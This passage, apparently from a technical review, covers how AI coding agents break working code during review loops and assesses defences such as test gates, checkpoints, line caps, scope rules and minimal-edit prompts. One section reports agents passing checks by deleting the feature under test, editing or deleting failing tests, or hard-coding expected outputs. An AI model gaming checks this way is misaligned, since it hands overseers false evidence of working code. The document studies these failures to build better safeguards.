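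Which model looks worst can also depend on how churn is measured. On the 50 smaller programs in the refactoring experiment, GPT-5.4 added and later removed an average of 13 classes or methods per program, compared with 1.5 for GPT-5.5. Under 4% of Claude Opus 4.8's edits returned to code it had already changed, compared with 23% to 25% for the GPT models. But after the first turn in which it made no changes, it went on to change 6.7 times as many lines as the original program contained, more than any other model. Jiang and colleagues measured the size and quality of the edits but didn't count regressions, so these figures don't show which model broke the most code.

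Some churn is a normal part of building software. *Between the Commits* (2026) traced the history of a codebase written entirely by Claude and found that 270 of 400 blocks of code that changed once or twice had proactive changes rather than reactions to a problem. The history also left out mistakes that tests caught before a commit, so churn can both overstate and understate harm in the same project.

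Large edits tend to accompany failed builds. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) read 306 bug fixes by agents that projects had rejected. The fixes with technical problems, nearly all of which were failed automatic checks, were the largest, with a median of 293 changed lines. Rejection records are a poor way to count regressions, however, because only one of the 306 fixes was rejected explicitly for breaking existing behaviour, and 151 had no clear reason for rejection.

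User complaints are more direct. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, separates corrections (the user redirects the agent), rejections (the user refuses or undoes its work), and reports that something is broken. Only reports of breakage clearly point to faulty code, and the fault may be older than the edit.

### Follow-up fixes to agents' pull requests

The best field evidence comes from tracking agents' code after projects accept it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 agent-written pull requests for 30 days after merging. Within that time, 22.9% were followed by a bug fix to at least one of the same files. After people and an AI judge compared the changes, only 4.5% of all the pull requests had a confirmed fix for a bug they had introduced. Counting every later fix to the same files would therefore overstate the problem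 about fivefold.

Agents' pull requests needed confirmed fixes more often than people's did. Within the same projects and period, the odds were 1.62 times as high (uncertainty range 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes arrived in the first week, so even brief monitoring is useful. The true rates are probably higher, because the method misses fixes made in other files, after more than 30 days, or as part of other work. The pull requests date from late 2024 to mid-2025, so current agents may do better or worse.

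These figures don't measure how many of the bugs came from review, because a follow-up fix may correct a mistake in the first draft, and many agent pull requests get no recorded human review. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a confirmed fix, after allowing for the number of files. A pull request with ten times the churn had only 1.3 times the odds. Repeated revision during review may introduce bugs, or difficult tasks may both need more commits and produce more bugs. In both cases, a pull request with many commits deserves a closer look before it is merged.

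### Edit cycles in recorded sessions

Recordings of agents at work show backtracking that doesn't appear in commits. In *AgentLens*, a separate project from the benchmark of the same name, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,815 attempts by eight models to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified. They found "regression loops" in 38.7% of successful sessions and 39.5% of failed ones. Here the term refers to returning to an earlier stage of work, such as from testing to reading code, not to broken behaviour. These loops were more common in the sessions the researchers rated best than in those they thought had succeeded by luck (47.6% against 18.0%), partly because the best sessions were longer.

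Repeating cycles of actions were a slightly better warning sign. They appeared in 44.5% of failed sessions and 33.6% of successful ones. But because most sessions succeeded, about 56% of the sessions with a cycle still ended with a patch that passed its tests. A pipeline that rejected the patch from every such session would throw away more good patches than bad ones.

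## Gating each edit with tests and restoring the last good version

Running the tests before and after an edit shows whether it broke anything they cover, and a pipeline can use that result to decide whether to keep the edit. A gate is an automatic check that an edit must pass before it replaces the current version. A checkpoint is the last version that passed, saved so that the pipeline can restore it. A fixer may still write a bad edit in response to a wrong comment, but a gate can keep the next round from starting with that edit.

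### How a gate works

Gao and colleagues describe a gate that handles one revision at a time. In outline, the pipeline does the following:

1. Run a named set of tests on the current version. Store the report with a fingerprint of the code and a fingerprint of the tests.
2. Before using a report, compare its fingerprints with those of the current code and tests. If either differs, discard the report and run the tests again.
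3. Ask the fixer for one of three actions: keep the code, patch it, or escalate, which means stopping and giving a reason.
4. Apply any patch to a separate copy and run the gate's tests there.
5. If the copy passes, make it the current version and the new checkpoint. If it fails, discard it and stay with the current version or restore the checkpoint.
6. Stop when the current version meets the rule for finishing, or when the budget runs out.

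The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file's text. Changing a single character gives a different hash, so the pipeline can automatically detect when a report describes another version. The stale cipher report would have failed this check because it would have carried the hash of the version that shifted by 12.

The pipeline can refresh a test report by running the tests again, but review comments are harder to refresh. If a reviewer raises three findings and the fixer resolves the first, the code's hash changes, and the other two findings no longer match it even if they are still true. The pipeline can recheck a finding that came with a failing input by rerunning that input. Otherwise, the reviewer has to look at the code again.

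Asking for a named action also makes clear how to interpret an odd reply. In five trials, Gao and colleagues' smaller model received a correct program and answered only "STATUS: DONE". These replies counted as broken programs because they contained no code to run. A pipeline that treats such a reply as "keep" would have preserved the correct program each time.

Gao and colleagues replayed the breakages from their single-revision experiment to see what each part of the gate contributes. In that experiment, each model received a correct program 675 times with various kinds of feedback.

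| Protection | Breakages, 7B model | Breakages, 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 69 |
| Reject reports about other versions | 7 | 35 |
| Also require one of the three actions | 2 | 33 |
| Test each patch and keep a checkpoint | 0 | 2 |

The fingerprints caught every breakage that followed a stale report. But the larger model also broke correct programs when the feedback was current, neutral or missing, and catching those breakages required running tests on the patch.

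The team also has to decide what counts as passing. If the gate requires every test to pass, it rejects an edit that repairs three of five failing tests, even if the edit breaks nothing. A looser rule accepts any edit that doesn't cause a previously passing test to fail. This keeps partial repairs, but it also accepts edits that don't change any test result.

Under either rule, the tests must cover the newest feature. In Imbue's experiment, a gate that ran only the project's old tests would have accepted the edit that broke the new Ansible feature, and the broken version would have replaced the good checkpoint.

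### Testing the code against the proposed fix

When a reviewer rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, a gate can also check the reviewer by running both versions on the same tests to see whether the correction improves anything. Jin and Chen's Fix-guided Verification Filter does this with the benchmark's own tests and extra ones that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

The `can_read` function can illustrate all four outcomes. For a list of three items, three tests check that position −1 returns false, position 2 returns true and position 3 returns false. The finished function passes all three. An early draft without the check for negative positions returns true for −1 and fails.

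| Outcome | Code under review | Reviewer's fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Finished function | Write the last line as `i <= len(items) - 1` | Overturns the rejection, since both versions behave the same |
| Fix breaks it | Finished function | Write the last line as `i <= len(items)` | Overturns the rejection, since the fix fails at position 3 |
| Fix repairs it | Early draft | Add the check for negative positions | Lets the rejection stand |
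| Both fail | Early draft | Write the last line as `i <= len(items)` | Asks the reviewer to judge again |

When both versions fail, the filter switches to the benchmark's own tests and shows the reviewer which ones failed. The reviewer gets up to two more attempts, after which the original rejection stands. Both versions can also fail because a test is wrong. For example, if GPT-4o had written a test that expected position 3 to be readable, the finished function and its equivalent rewrite would both fail it.

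In a review loop, only the third outcome justifies an edit. The first, an equivalent rewrite, does no immediate harm, but it adds churn, and two versions that give the same results on a handful of tests may still differ on some other input.

Jin and Chen applied the filter to the prompt that had produced the most false rejections, which asks for an explanation and a fix. The reported results are averages over their five models.

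| Collection | Correct programs rejected, before | After | Buggy programs accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

The filter removed more than half of the false rejections in each collection, but it also led the reviewers to accept slightly more buggy programs. Those extra programs had passed the available tests, which Jin and Chen say are often shallow in QuixBugs.

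A serious objection to these results is that the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which also define a correct solution, so it had something close to an answer key. A project under review rarely has one, particularly for new code. Jin and Chen acknowledge that the filter is only as good as its tests, but they don't report how well it works with GPT-4o's tests alone, which is the figure a team would need.

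After filtering, GPT-4o still rejected 40% of correct MBPP programs. The benchmark's tests can't explain this, because correct solutions pass them by construction. The likelier causes are mistakes in the generated tests and rejections without a usable fix, which the filter ignores.

### What gates achieved in experiments

Gao and colleagues first tested gates on the 900 runs they had already recorded, in which a small model revised short functions three times. They compared rules for deciding which version to accept as finished. The model received feedback from one set of tests, the visible tests, and never saw a second set, the challenge tests.

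| Rule for accepting a version | Runs with an accepted version | Wrong, of those accepted | Accepted and correct, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declares it finished | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% |
| It also passes the visible tests | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% |
| It also passes the challenge tests | 77.8% | 0% | 77.8% |

The model nearly always marked its first revision as finished. Adding the visible tests prevented 248 of the 265 wrong acceptances. It also produced more correct results, because a failed test triggered another revision.

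The zero in the last row comes from runs on only 30 functions, so the true error rate could be as high as 9.5%. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed the visible tests, the challenge tests and a third, hidden set, so some of the improvement follows from how they defined correctness.

A replay also can't show how a fixer behaves after a gate has rejected its patch, so Gao and colleagues ran a live comparison with the same small model and 27 of the functions. Each run started from a correct or a wrong version and allowed up to three steps. Every patch the pipeline could read replaced the current version in the runs without the gate, while the gated runs required a patch to pass the challenge tests first.

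| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs broken, of 135 | 13 | 0 |
| Wrong programs repaired, of 135 | 100 | 93 |
| Correct and accepted as finished, of 270 | 219 | 211 |

The gate prevented all 13 breakages but also lost seven repairs. The breakages came from only three functions, so the difference could still be due to chance. If these rates hold, the gate leaves more programs correct than having no gate, as long as fewer than about 65% are wrong to begin with. A pipeline whose first drafts usually work is well below that threshold.

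Even so, the gate did not meet the criterion the researchers had set in advance, which was to reduce the number of wrong programs accepted as finished without lowering correct acceptances by more than five percentage points. One wrong program was accepted without the gate and none with it, which is too few to show a reduction. Correct acceptances fell by 3.0 points, but the uncertainty range included a drop as large as 8.5 points.

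The runs with the gate ended with 228 correct programs, six more than the runs without it, but the pipeline accepted only 211 of them as finished. So the gate kept more code working, and the shortfall in acceptances seems to have come from correct programs that never got final approval. Someone who has to inspect every unfinished run would notice the extra work.

The researchers also tried the gate on 24 real bugs from nine Python projects, with four models making 288 attempts each. These trials provide very little evidence, because the agents hardly ever finished. The pipelines accepted 5, 12, 6 and 4 results for the four models, or 27 out of 1,152 attempts. For the first model, the gate blocked four wrong results and the only correct one. For the second, the gate accepted nine results, six of them wrong. All six came from two bugs for which the gate's tests were too weak.

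With the other two models, the gated pipeline accepted ten results, all correct, and the ungated one accepted none. This difference may not be due to the gate itself, because the gated pipeline could accept a checkpoint automatically, while the ungated one had to wait for the agent to submit its work. Trials with stronger models would be more informative, since these two usually ran out of permitted actions before finishing.

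### Regressions that the tests don't cover

A gate can block only the regressions that its tests detect. The best evidence on what tests miss comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, which gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, sequences of 20 requests on real Python projects. After each request, BOBA ran hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones.

Agents broke a passing test at some point in 23% to 43% of the sequences, depending on the model. In 1,111 (89%) of the 1,251 examined requests where an existing test broke, the agent broke a hidden test for one of its own earlier requests. In 126, it broke only the project's original tests. So a gate built from the original tests would have missed most of these regressions.

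The agents ran tests themselves before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests for the current request almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% versus 8.6%). An agent that misunderstands a request will probably write tests with the same misunderstanding.

Adding tests to the gate for each accepted request helps only if the tests are good. Goel and colleagues used mutation testing to measure the quality of agents' tests, planting 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had written for 271 tasks.

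| Tests | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|
| Existing regression tests | 45.6% |
| Tests the agent added or changed | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's own tests for the task | 77.1% |

The first figure covers only the existing tests in files that the agent edited, so a project's full suite would probably catch more. Adding the agent's tests to a gate is worthwhile, but even the benchmark's tests missed nearly a quarter of the bugs. They caught 81.5% of the bugs that changed a comparison, such as `<` to `<=`, so they would have missed roughly one in five mistakes like the one in `can_read`.

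The agents' tests caught 73.2% of the bugs planted in code the task needed but only 31.2% of those in unnecessary code. The benchmark's tests also caught 31.2% of the bugs in unnecessary code. The low rate is partly a matter of definition, because Goel and colleagues called a block unnecessary if the benchmark's tests still passed without it. Still, a test gate tends to be weakest on the extra code that a fixer adds when it does more than the task requires.

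A test written after the code may simply record what the code does, including its mistakes, and a gate that uses the test will then reject edits that correct them. In 52% of the patches that included tests, the agent wrote all the tests after its last necessary change to the code. Only 8.7% of these patches had a record of a test that failed before the fix and passed afterwards.

Another of their experiments comes close to measuring how often a gate accepts edits that break working code. A program removed blocks of code from finished patches, keeping each removal if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. Afterward, 10.9% of 2,495 working patches failed the benchmark's tests. The program never removed a patch's only block, so the 1,468 single-block patches were unchanged. All the failures were among the other 1,027, about a quarter of which broke. Deleting code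 is cruder than most responses to a review comment, so a fixer's edits should cause undetected failures less often, but many teams would consider the gate used here strict.

### Using another model as the gate

The model reviewers in BOBA were not accurate enough to approve each edit when tests are missing. Ten models judged finished implementations, half of which were wrong. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

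Requiring two models to agree helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two models wrongly approves 10% of bad edits. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve only 1% of bad edits. But Gao and colleagues found that two Qwen models both approved wrong programs 6 percentage points more often than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. With the same excess, the two models in this example would both approve 7% of bad edits, which is not much better than the 10% for one model alone.

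A model from another family made less correlated mistakes, but it was a much worse judge. When each model accepted 70% of the versions, 24% of those that model accepted were wrong, compared with 4% to 5% for the Qwen models. Choosing a second model just because a different company made it could therefore weaken the gate.

### When the gate is wrong

A gate can also reject a good edit because a test is flaky or because a generated test has the wrong expected answer. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes FixAudit, a system that trains one small model both to repair programs and to write tests that expose their bugs. While developing it, the researchers found wrong expected answers in 24.4% of the generated tests they could check for one collection of programming problems and 29.2% for another.

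A gate that enforced those tests would often reject correct code or push a fixer into breaking it. FixAudit therefore shows the fixer a generated test as a hint, without requiring the repair to pass it. When Tang and colleagues required repairs to pass the test during training, the share of problems solved fell from 34.7% to 31.1%. This suggests that in a review loop, a newly generated test can prompt a closer look but shouldn't block an edit until someone has checked the test against the requirements.

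BOBA measured how false alarms affect working code by telling GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that randomly chosen correct submissions had failed verification, then letting them attempt repairs. About 98% of these needless repair rounds left the code passing. False alarms on 10% of correct submissions lowered the share of completed projects by at most 2 percentage points, but false alarms on half of them removed most of the benefit of verification.

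After wrong feedback, these two models broke something about 2% of the time, compared with 6% in the invented example of 1,000 findings. That is encouraging about wrong feedback in general, but the models were told only that verification had failed. A false review comment usually points to a line and often includes a patch, which can lead the fixer to make a specific wrong edit.

Reports of real failures can also lead to regressions. When the researchers sent the same short message after submissions that had actually failed, the models completed more of the projects, but the share of projects with a regression rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. A repair therefore needs to pass the gate as well, even when a failed test prompted it.

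Telling the fixer which tests failed also helps. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong. But the fixer can then write code that passes only those tests, so a careful team would hold some tests back for the final check.

### Agents that remove what the gate checks

Sometimes the easiest way to pass a check is to delete what it examines. *Fixed or Deleted?* measured this with 25 pull requests that each added a small feature but broke one of the project's rules, for example by making one part of the program depend on another it should not use. Three Claude models had to fix the violations. The table shows how often, in 125 runs, they removed the violation by deleting the feature.

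| Model | Working alone | With a checker's findings | With findings and a deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Without the deletion check, the violation was gone in 86% to 100% of the runs that used the checker, but the agents had repaired the code and kept the feature in only 71% to 86%. A gate that tested only for the violation would also have approved the edits that removed it by deleting the feature. Fable, the largest model, deleted features most often when it worked alone.

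The deletion check reports a new problem when the agent removes a file that the pull request added. It can miss deletions that leave the file in place. Across the whole study, 21 repairs kept a Python file but deleted the new behaviour inside it, and one agent emptied a file instead of removing it. The checker is a commercial product of the author's company, so an independent repeat would be valuable, but the basic finding is easy to believe because an agent told to remove a violation can do so by deleting everything around it.

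The paper also cites earlier work in which agents deleted or edited failing tests, or wrote the expected outputs directly into the program. A few precautions make this harder:

- Run the gate outside the agent's workspace, on a copy that the agent can't edit.
- Restore the protected test files from the checkpoint before each run, and run the agent's new tests separately.
- Compare the list of tests that ran with the previous list, and treat a missing or skipped test as a failure.
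- Include at least one test that fails if the new feature is absent.

Gao and colleagues released a program called StateSeal that applies a version of the first precaution. It checks each patch outside the agent's process and recomputes the fingerprints itself. It handled all 35 deliberate faults they tried, such as reused reports and malformed replies. This shows the mechanism works as designed, but they did not test whether it leads to better code.

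Protected tests will sometimes block a correct edit. If a finding correctly identifies a change in the required behaviour, the old test has to change too, but the fixer can't change it without approval. The "escalate" action works well here because a person can confirm the new requirement and update the test, and the gate can then check the edit against the updated test.

FixAudit builds a similar rule into training. A model that learns by reinforcement receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and repeats what earns more. In the first stage of repair training, Tang and colleagues gave the model a program and a test that it failed, and set the reward as follows:

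- 0 if the repaired program still fails that test
- 0 if it fails any test that the original program passed
- 1 otherwise

In a later stage, a repair earns 0.1 for each additional hidden test it passes, up to 1, plus a bonus of 1 if it passes them all. Any regression still reduces the reward to zero. A repair that fixes nine tests therefore earns 0.9 if it breaks none, but nothing if it breaks one. A reward based on the net gain in passing tests would have given the second repair almost as much as the first, teaching the model that some breakage is acceptable.

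The complete FixAudit system solved 34.7% of the competition problems, compared with 13.4% for the same model answering once without the extra training. It is unknown how much of this gain comes from the regression rule. Tang and colleagues tested six variants, each with one part removed or changed, but every variant that included repair training kept the rule. They also don't report how often the trained model broke tests that had been passing.

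## Limiting the size and scope of the edit

A gate that relies on tests is weakest on code a fixer adds beyond what the finding required. A pipeline can also limit the edit itself, in four main ways.

| Method | How to set it | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line cap | Choose the most lines the fixer may change for one finding | Large rewrites | Small edits that break something |
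| Scope rule | List the files or functions the fixer may change | Edits elsewhere in the project | Bad edits in the permitted places |
| Permission to skip | Tell the fixer it may leave a finding unresolved | Edits the fixer is unsure about | Confident mistakes |
| Trimming | Remove unneeded changes after the edit | Optional extras | Errors in the part of the edit that is needed |

### A cap on changed lines

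A 20-line cap would have stopped the 113-line rewrite in the Ansible example and allowed the 4-line version, but it works less well on other edits. *Adversarial Review* describes a task in Astropy, an astronomy library, that called for a new option for writing tables. An agent working without a reviewer solved it in 24 lines. In another attempt, a reviewer asked during planning what would happen if the user called `read()` separately. The agent added a `read()` method that the task didn't require and removed an existing variable, and its 32-line patch failed the hidden tests.

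| Edit | Lines | Result | With a 20-line cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansible, from summary comments | 4 | Nothing broke | Allowed, correctly |
| Ansible, from full comments | 113 | New feature broke | Blocked, correctly |
| Cipher shift changed from 4 to 12 | 1 | Function broke | Allowed, wrongly |
| Debian's change to OpenSSL | 2 | Keys became guessable | Allowed, wrongly |
| Astropy, without a reviewer | 24 | Passed hidden tests | Blocked, wrongly |
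| Astropy, after the reviewer's question | 32 | Failed hidden tests | Blocked, correctly |

A 30-line cap would have classified both Astropy patches correctly, but only someone who already knew the results could have picked that number. Any cap low enough to block the cipher or OpenSSL edits would also have blocked nearly every other edit.

A cap also blocks correct fixes that have to touch many places. Suppose a function needs a new argument and twelve other files call it. The fixer has to replace 13 lines, one in the function and one in each file, which makes 26 counting both old and new lines. The pipeline should therefore send an oversized edit to a person instead of discarding it.

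A team can set the cap above nearly all the edits it has accepted in response to single findings. In Imbue's trials, Opus changed about 10 lines on average, but its largest edits were 52 and 58 lines, so even a careful fixer will sometimes exceed 20. Whole pull requests are a poor guide because they are often much larger. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests for speeding up software changed a median of 130.5 lines, compared with 81 for people's.

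The cap should count deletions as well as additions, since the OpenSSL change only removed lines. A net count, which subtracts deleted lines from added ones, would be zero for a complete rewrite if the new code were as long as the old.

A fixer can also stay under a cap by making many small edits. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives an example of a rule that prevents this. Once an agent has changed more than 1,000 lines since its last passing security scan, the rule blocks further edits until the code passes another scan. A review loop could do the same with tests and a lower limit.

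### What is known about caps

No published trial seems to have compared the same review loop with and without a line cap. The closest work is *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026), which had models revise short programs for ten rounds. Its gate ran tests and a security scanner, limited the lines added and deleted in each round, and protected code that mattered for security. With the full system, 2.1% of runs ended with more hidden security problems than they started with, compared with 12.5% without protection.

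Chen and colleagues never tested the line limit by itself, so the limit may have contributed little. In an earlier experiment without the gate, the number of lines changed was only weakly correlated with worse security (0.07 to 0.16, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The requests came from a fixed list of tasks, such as adding features or improving speed, rather than from a reviewer.

Experiments in related areas suggest that the effect of capping edit size depends on the model and the task. In *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), the coding agent Codex repaired programs after changes to an interface they relied on. It succeeded in 46 of 48 cases with a stated limit of two changed fields and in 47 of 48 with no limit. *ContractRL* (2026), which concerns the repair of faulty requests to software tools, found a clearer trade-off, in which a larger edit budget produced more successful repairs but also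 more unwanted changes.

Some models add nearly as many lines as they are allowed. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), agents improved the software that surrounds a language model. The limit on added lines fell from 500 in the first round to 100 by the fifth. Two GLM models added 498 and 496 lines in the first round, while two GPT models stayed below the limit. A generous cap may therefore not restrain a fixer that tends to overreach.

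### Which files and functions may change

A scope rule is easiest to set when a finding points to a particular place. The rule can then allow the fixer to change only that file or function and its tests, and stop the round if anything else changes. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a similar rule, in which each task declares the files it will change and an automatic comparison of file inventories catches changes to any others. Such limits appear to be rare. The paper cites a survey of 10,008 code repositories in which fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declared permission boundaries.

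Scope rules are most useful when the reviewer asks only for tests. When Sonnet broke qutebrowser, the reviewer had asked for tests, but Sonnet also rewrote the rounding arithmetic. Restricting it to test files would have prevented that rewrite, whereas a line cap might have allowed it if it was short. Most of Vet's findings on correct patches were also requests for tests, so a test-files-only rule would cover many of the findings that put working code at risk.

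A rule limiting which files an agent may edit can't stop a bad edit inside a permitted file. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) points out that the agent could still change a function's signature (its name and inputs), which can break every program that calls the function.

Limiting the fixer to one function is stricter but has the same weakness. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a bug in a program that decodes messages from a device. The correct fix added one check before one read. The model added six checks in the same method, and one of them could make the program read part of a timestamp as status data. The tests still passed because none covered an incomplete message.

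A rule that limits where an agent can edit can also block the right fix. *Adversarial Review* describes a second case, in which clearing a chart in the plotting library Matplotlib lost the settings that hid some of its labels. Two methods wrote patches of 45 and 50 lines for the file where the symptom appeared, and both failed the hidden tests. The third changed about 20 lines in another file, where the settings were being erased, and passed. Restricting changes to the place where the symptom appeared would have allowed both failed patches and blocked the working one.

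Limiting the number of files is simpler, and *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents follow constraints, includes an automatic check for this. But the number of files is a crude measure. In the pull requests for speeding up software, agents and people both changed a median of three files, though the agents changed more lines.

### Permission to skip a finding

Imbue tried changing the fixer's instructions instead of restricting its edits. It originally told the fixer to fix the issues in the review comments. In one softer version, it asked the fixer to address them "when you are confident the fix is correct." In another, it told the fixer to decide whether it could fix each issue without breaking existing behaviour, and to skip "any issue where you are not confident."

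All the softer versions reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its worst regressions, and the exact wording made little difference. Opus was largely unaffected, probably because its edits were already small. Imbue doesn't report how many valid findings Sonnet skipped. In FixedBench, permission to leave the code alone prevented many needless edits but also made agents more likely to leave real bugs unfixed.

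This kind of permission can't stop a fixer that is confident and wrong. Sonnet judged the failing qutebrowser test unrelated to its edit, so asking whether it was confident might not have helped. The pipeline should also record each skipped finding and the reason, because Imbue recommends that people focus on what the fixer skips.

A prompt can also warn the author agent that the reviewer may be mistaken. In *GenoMAS* (Liu, Li and Wang, 2025), a team of agents writes programs to analyse genetic data. A reviewer agent either approves the code or sends it back, and the revision prompt includes this warning. The warning addresses false alarms, while Imbue's wording addresses findings that the fixer can't handle safely. The benchmark results for *GenoMAS* are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the warning helps.

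### Prompts that ask for small edits

Zhu and colleagues tested the simplest kind of minimal-edit prompt. They asked models to fix a short function, then repeated the request and added "but keep as much of the original code as possible." They measured excess editing as the share of the function that a model changed beyond the smallest possible repair.

The clause reduced excess editing in all 50 combinations of model and setting, from an average of 19.5% to 13.1%, and raised the share of functions that passed their tests by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 at high effort improved from 29.9% to 15.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits, barely changed.

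Errors in the boundaries of a list slice led to the most excess editing (35.3%). Zhu and colleagues think a tiny boundary bug can make the surrounding code look unsafe too. If so, a false comment about an off-by-one error could lead to much more than one bad line.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar comparison with older models. Without the instruction to make minimal edits, the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's changes that were needed fell by 40 percentage points. The paper calls such instructions "necessary but insufficient" because the models still tend to regenerate code unless told not to.

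The evidence from whole projects is less encouraging. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung et al., 2026) compared patches from 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified. On average, patches were 209% larger than the developers' when the system's prompt explicitly asked for minimal changes, 191% larger when it had no such instruction, and 50% larger when it gave only implicit guidance.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues changed only one clause, but their functions averaged about ten lines. Luo and colleagues studied real projects, but the 28 systems also differed in their models, tools and procedures. Some designers may have added the instruction because their system made large edits. Goel and colleagues planned to test such prompts on whole projects, which could have helped settle the question, but did not run the experiment.

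Luo and colleagues found that systems that revised their patches repeatedly produced patches 406% larger than the developers', compared with 96% larger for systems that didn't. The comparison can't prove that revision caused the difference, but it gives a team a reason to check the total size of the change after every round of review.

Teams trying a minimal-edit prompt could start from the one in *CROCODIL* (2026). It tells the model to "Change only what the fix requires", keep existing names and control flow, and leave error messages alone unless the error itself has changed. Before submitting, the model has to check whether every changed line is necessary.

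### What large patches contain

Line caps and minimal-edit prompts both assume that smaller patches are better. Goel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, examined that assumption by identifying which parts of a patch the task needed. They studied 7,660 runs in which 18 models had solved a task, 6,728 on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages. Their method, Delta Residue Attribution, has four steps:

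1. Replay the agent's recorded edits and note which step last changed each line.
2. Divide the finished patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. A new file counts as one block.
3. Restore one block to its original state and rerun the task's tests. If they still pass, mark the block as unneeded. Put the block back and repeat with the next one.
4. Trace each unneeded block to the step that wrote it, such as debugging or making the fix.

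The paper illustrates this with a date-reading function that should return nothing when it gets empty text. The agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, a check on the type of input, a debugging message and a renamed variable. Of these, only undoing the fix makes the test fail, so only one block in four is needed.

Agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified were 2.33 times as long as developers' patches, mostly because of tests. The ratio fell to 1.09 without test files and to 0.86 for code alone, so the typical model changed slightly less code than the developers did. A cap on total lines would have penalized these agents mainly for writing tests.

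This is a good reason to count tests separately. A team could cap changes to the program, let the fixer add new tests freely, and require approval before it alters or deletes an existing test. But tests won't account for the extra size on every task. On DeepSWE, where most tasks build new features, 58% of the extra edits were code and only 26% were tests.

Goel and colleagues also found that the size of a block of code predicted no better than chance whether it was out of place, meaning outside every function the developers had changed. Their test for unneeded code was a better predictor. A large patch can therefore be mostly useful work, and harmful additions can appear even in a small one.

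Among the code blocks that counted as unneeded (11% of all blocks), 89% of those the researchers checked changed the program's behaviour. To see whether the developers had wanted the same behaviour, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write scripts that compared three versions of the program for each of 3,559 unneeded blocks: with the block, without it, and with the developers' fix. In 35% of cases, the developers' fix behaved like the version with the block, so the agent had probably written something useful that the tests didn't cover. In 45%, it behaved like the version without the block, so the agent had added behaviour that the developers had not.

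The same data give a rough idea of how well a function-level scope rule could work. If a rule had somehow limited each agent to the functions that the developers changed, it would have blocked 2,607 of the 14,591 code blocks examined. About 1,600 of those were unneeded, but the tests failed without the other 1,000 or so. Another 2,100 or so unneeded blocks were inside the permitted functions, so the rule would have let through more unneeded blocks than it stopped.

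The study covers only successful patches, so it can't show whether failed patches tend to be larger. It also covers complete solutions rather than responses to review comments. A 60-line patch may be reasonable for a new feature but far too large for a comment about a typo.

### Removing unneeded changes afterwards

Goel and colleagues tried two ways of trimming finished patches without using the benchmark's own tests. The first, pruning, is the block-removal experiment described in the section on gates, which relied on the agent's tests and the project's existing ones. For the second, self-audit, they asked a model to justify every block of the finished patch and dropped the blocks it couldn't justify. They judged the removals by a stricter standard, under which a block counted as needed if it made an untested part of the program match the developers' fix.

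| | Pruning | Self-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 2,495 | 6,345 |
| Code blocks removed | 863 | 1,238 |
| Removed blocks that were unneeded | 46% | 66% |
| Unneeded blocks found | 67% | 36% |
| Patches that still solved the task | 89% | 98% |

Pruning found about two thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Most of those mistakes involved behaviour that neither the agent's tests nor the existing tests covered. Self-audit was safer but missed nearly two thirds of the unneeded code. The two columns cover different patches because pruning works only if the agent left tests that can run separately and give the same result each time.

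A cleanup step that breaks one working patch in nine could do more damage than the overreach it is meant to correct. A more cautious design would use self-audit to suggest removals, test each one, and show a person any that change behaviour. The researchers tested the two methods only separately, so it isn't known how much combining them would help.

Stopping the agent earlier removed little of the unneeded code, because the agent had already written most of it by the time all its tests first passed. When Goel and colleagues cut runs off at that point, 97.3% of the patches still worked, but the number of code blocks fell only from 7,419 to 7,269.

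Asking a strong model to shorten a patch can also break it. Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished patches from four repair systems and asked for more concise versions. The patches became smaller, but each system lost 29 to 44 tasks it had previously solved.

The researchers then trained a smaller model specifically to shorten patches, and used it in a tool called RECAP. In its safest mode, RECAP runs tests on the shortened patch and returns the original if any fail. The patches were on average 242% larger than the developers' before shortening and 19% larger after it in this mode. Each system also solved 23 to 42 more tasks, because the model sometimes corrected a faulty patch while shortening it.

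That safety check used the benchmark's own tests, so RECAP could not lose a task that a system had already solved, but real projects don't have this guarantee.

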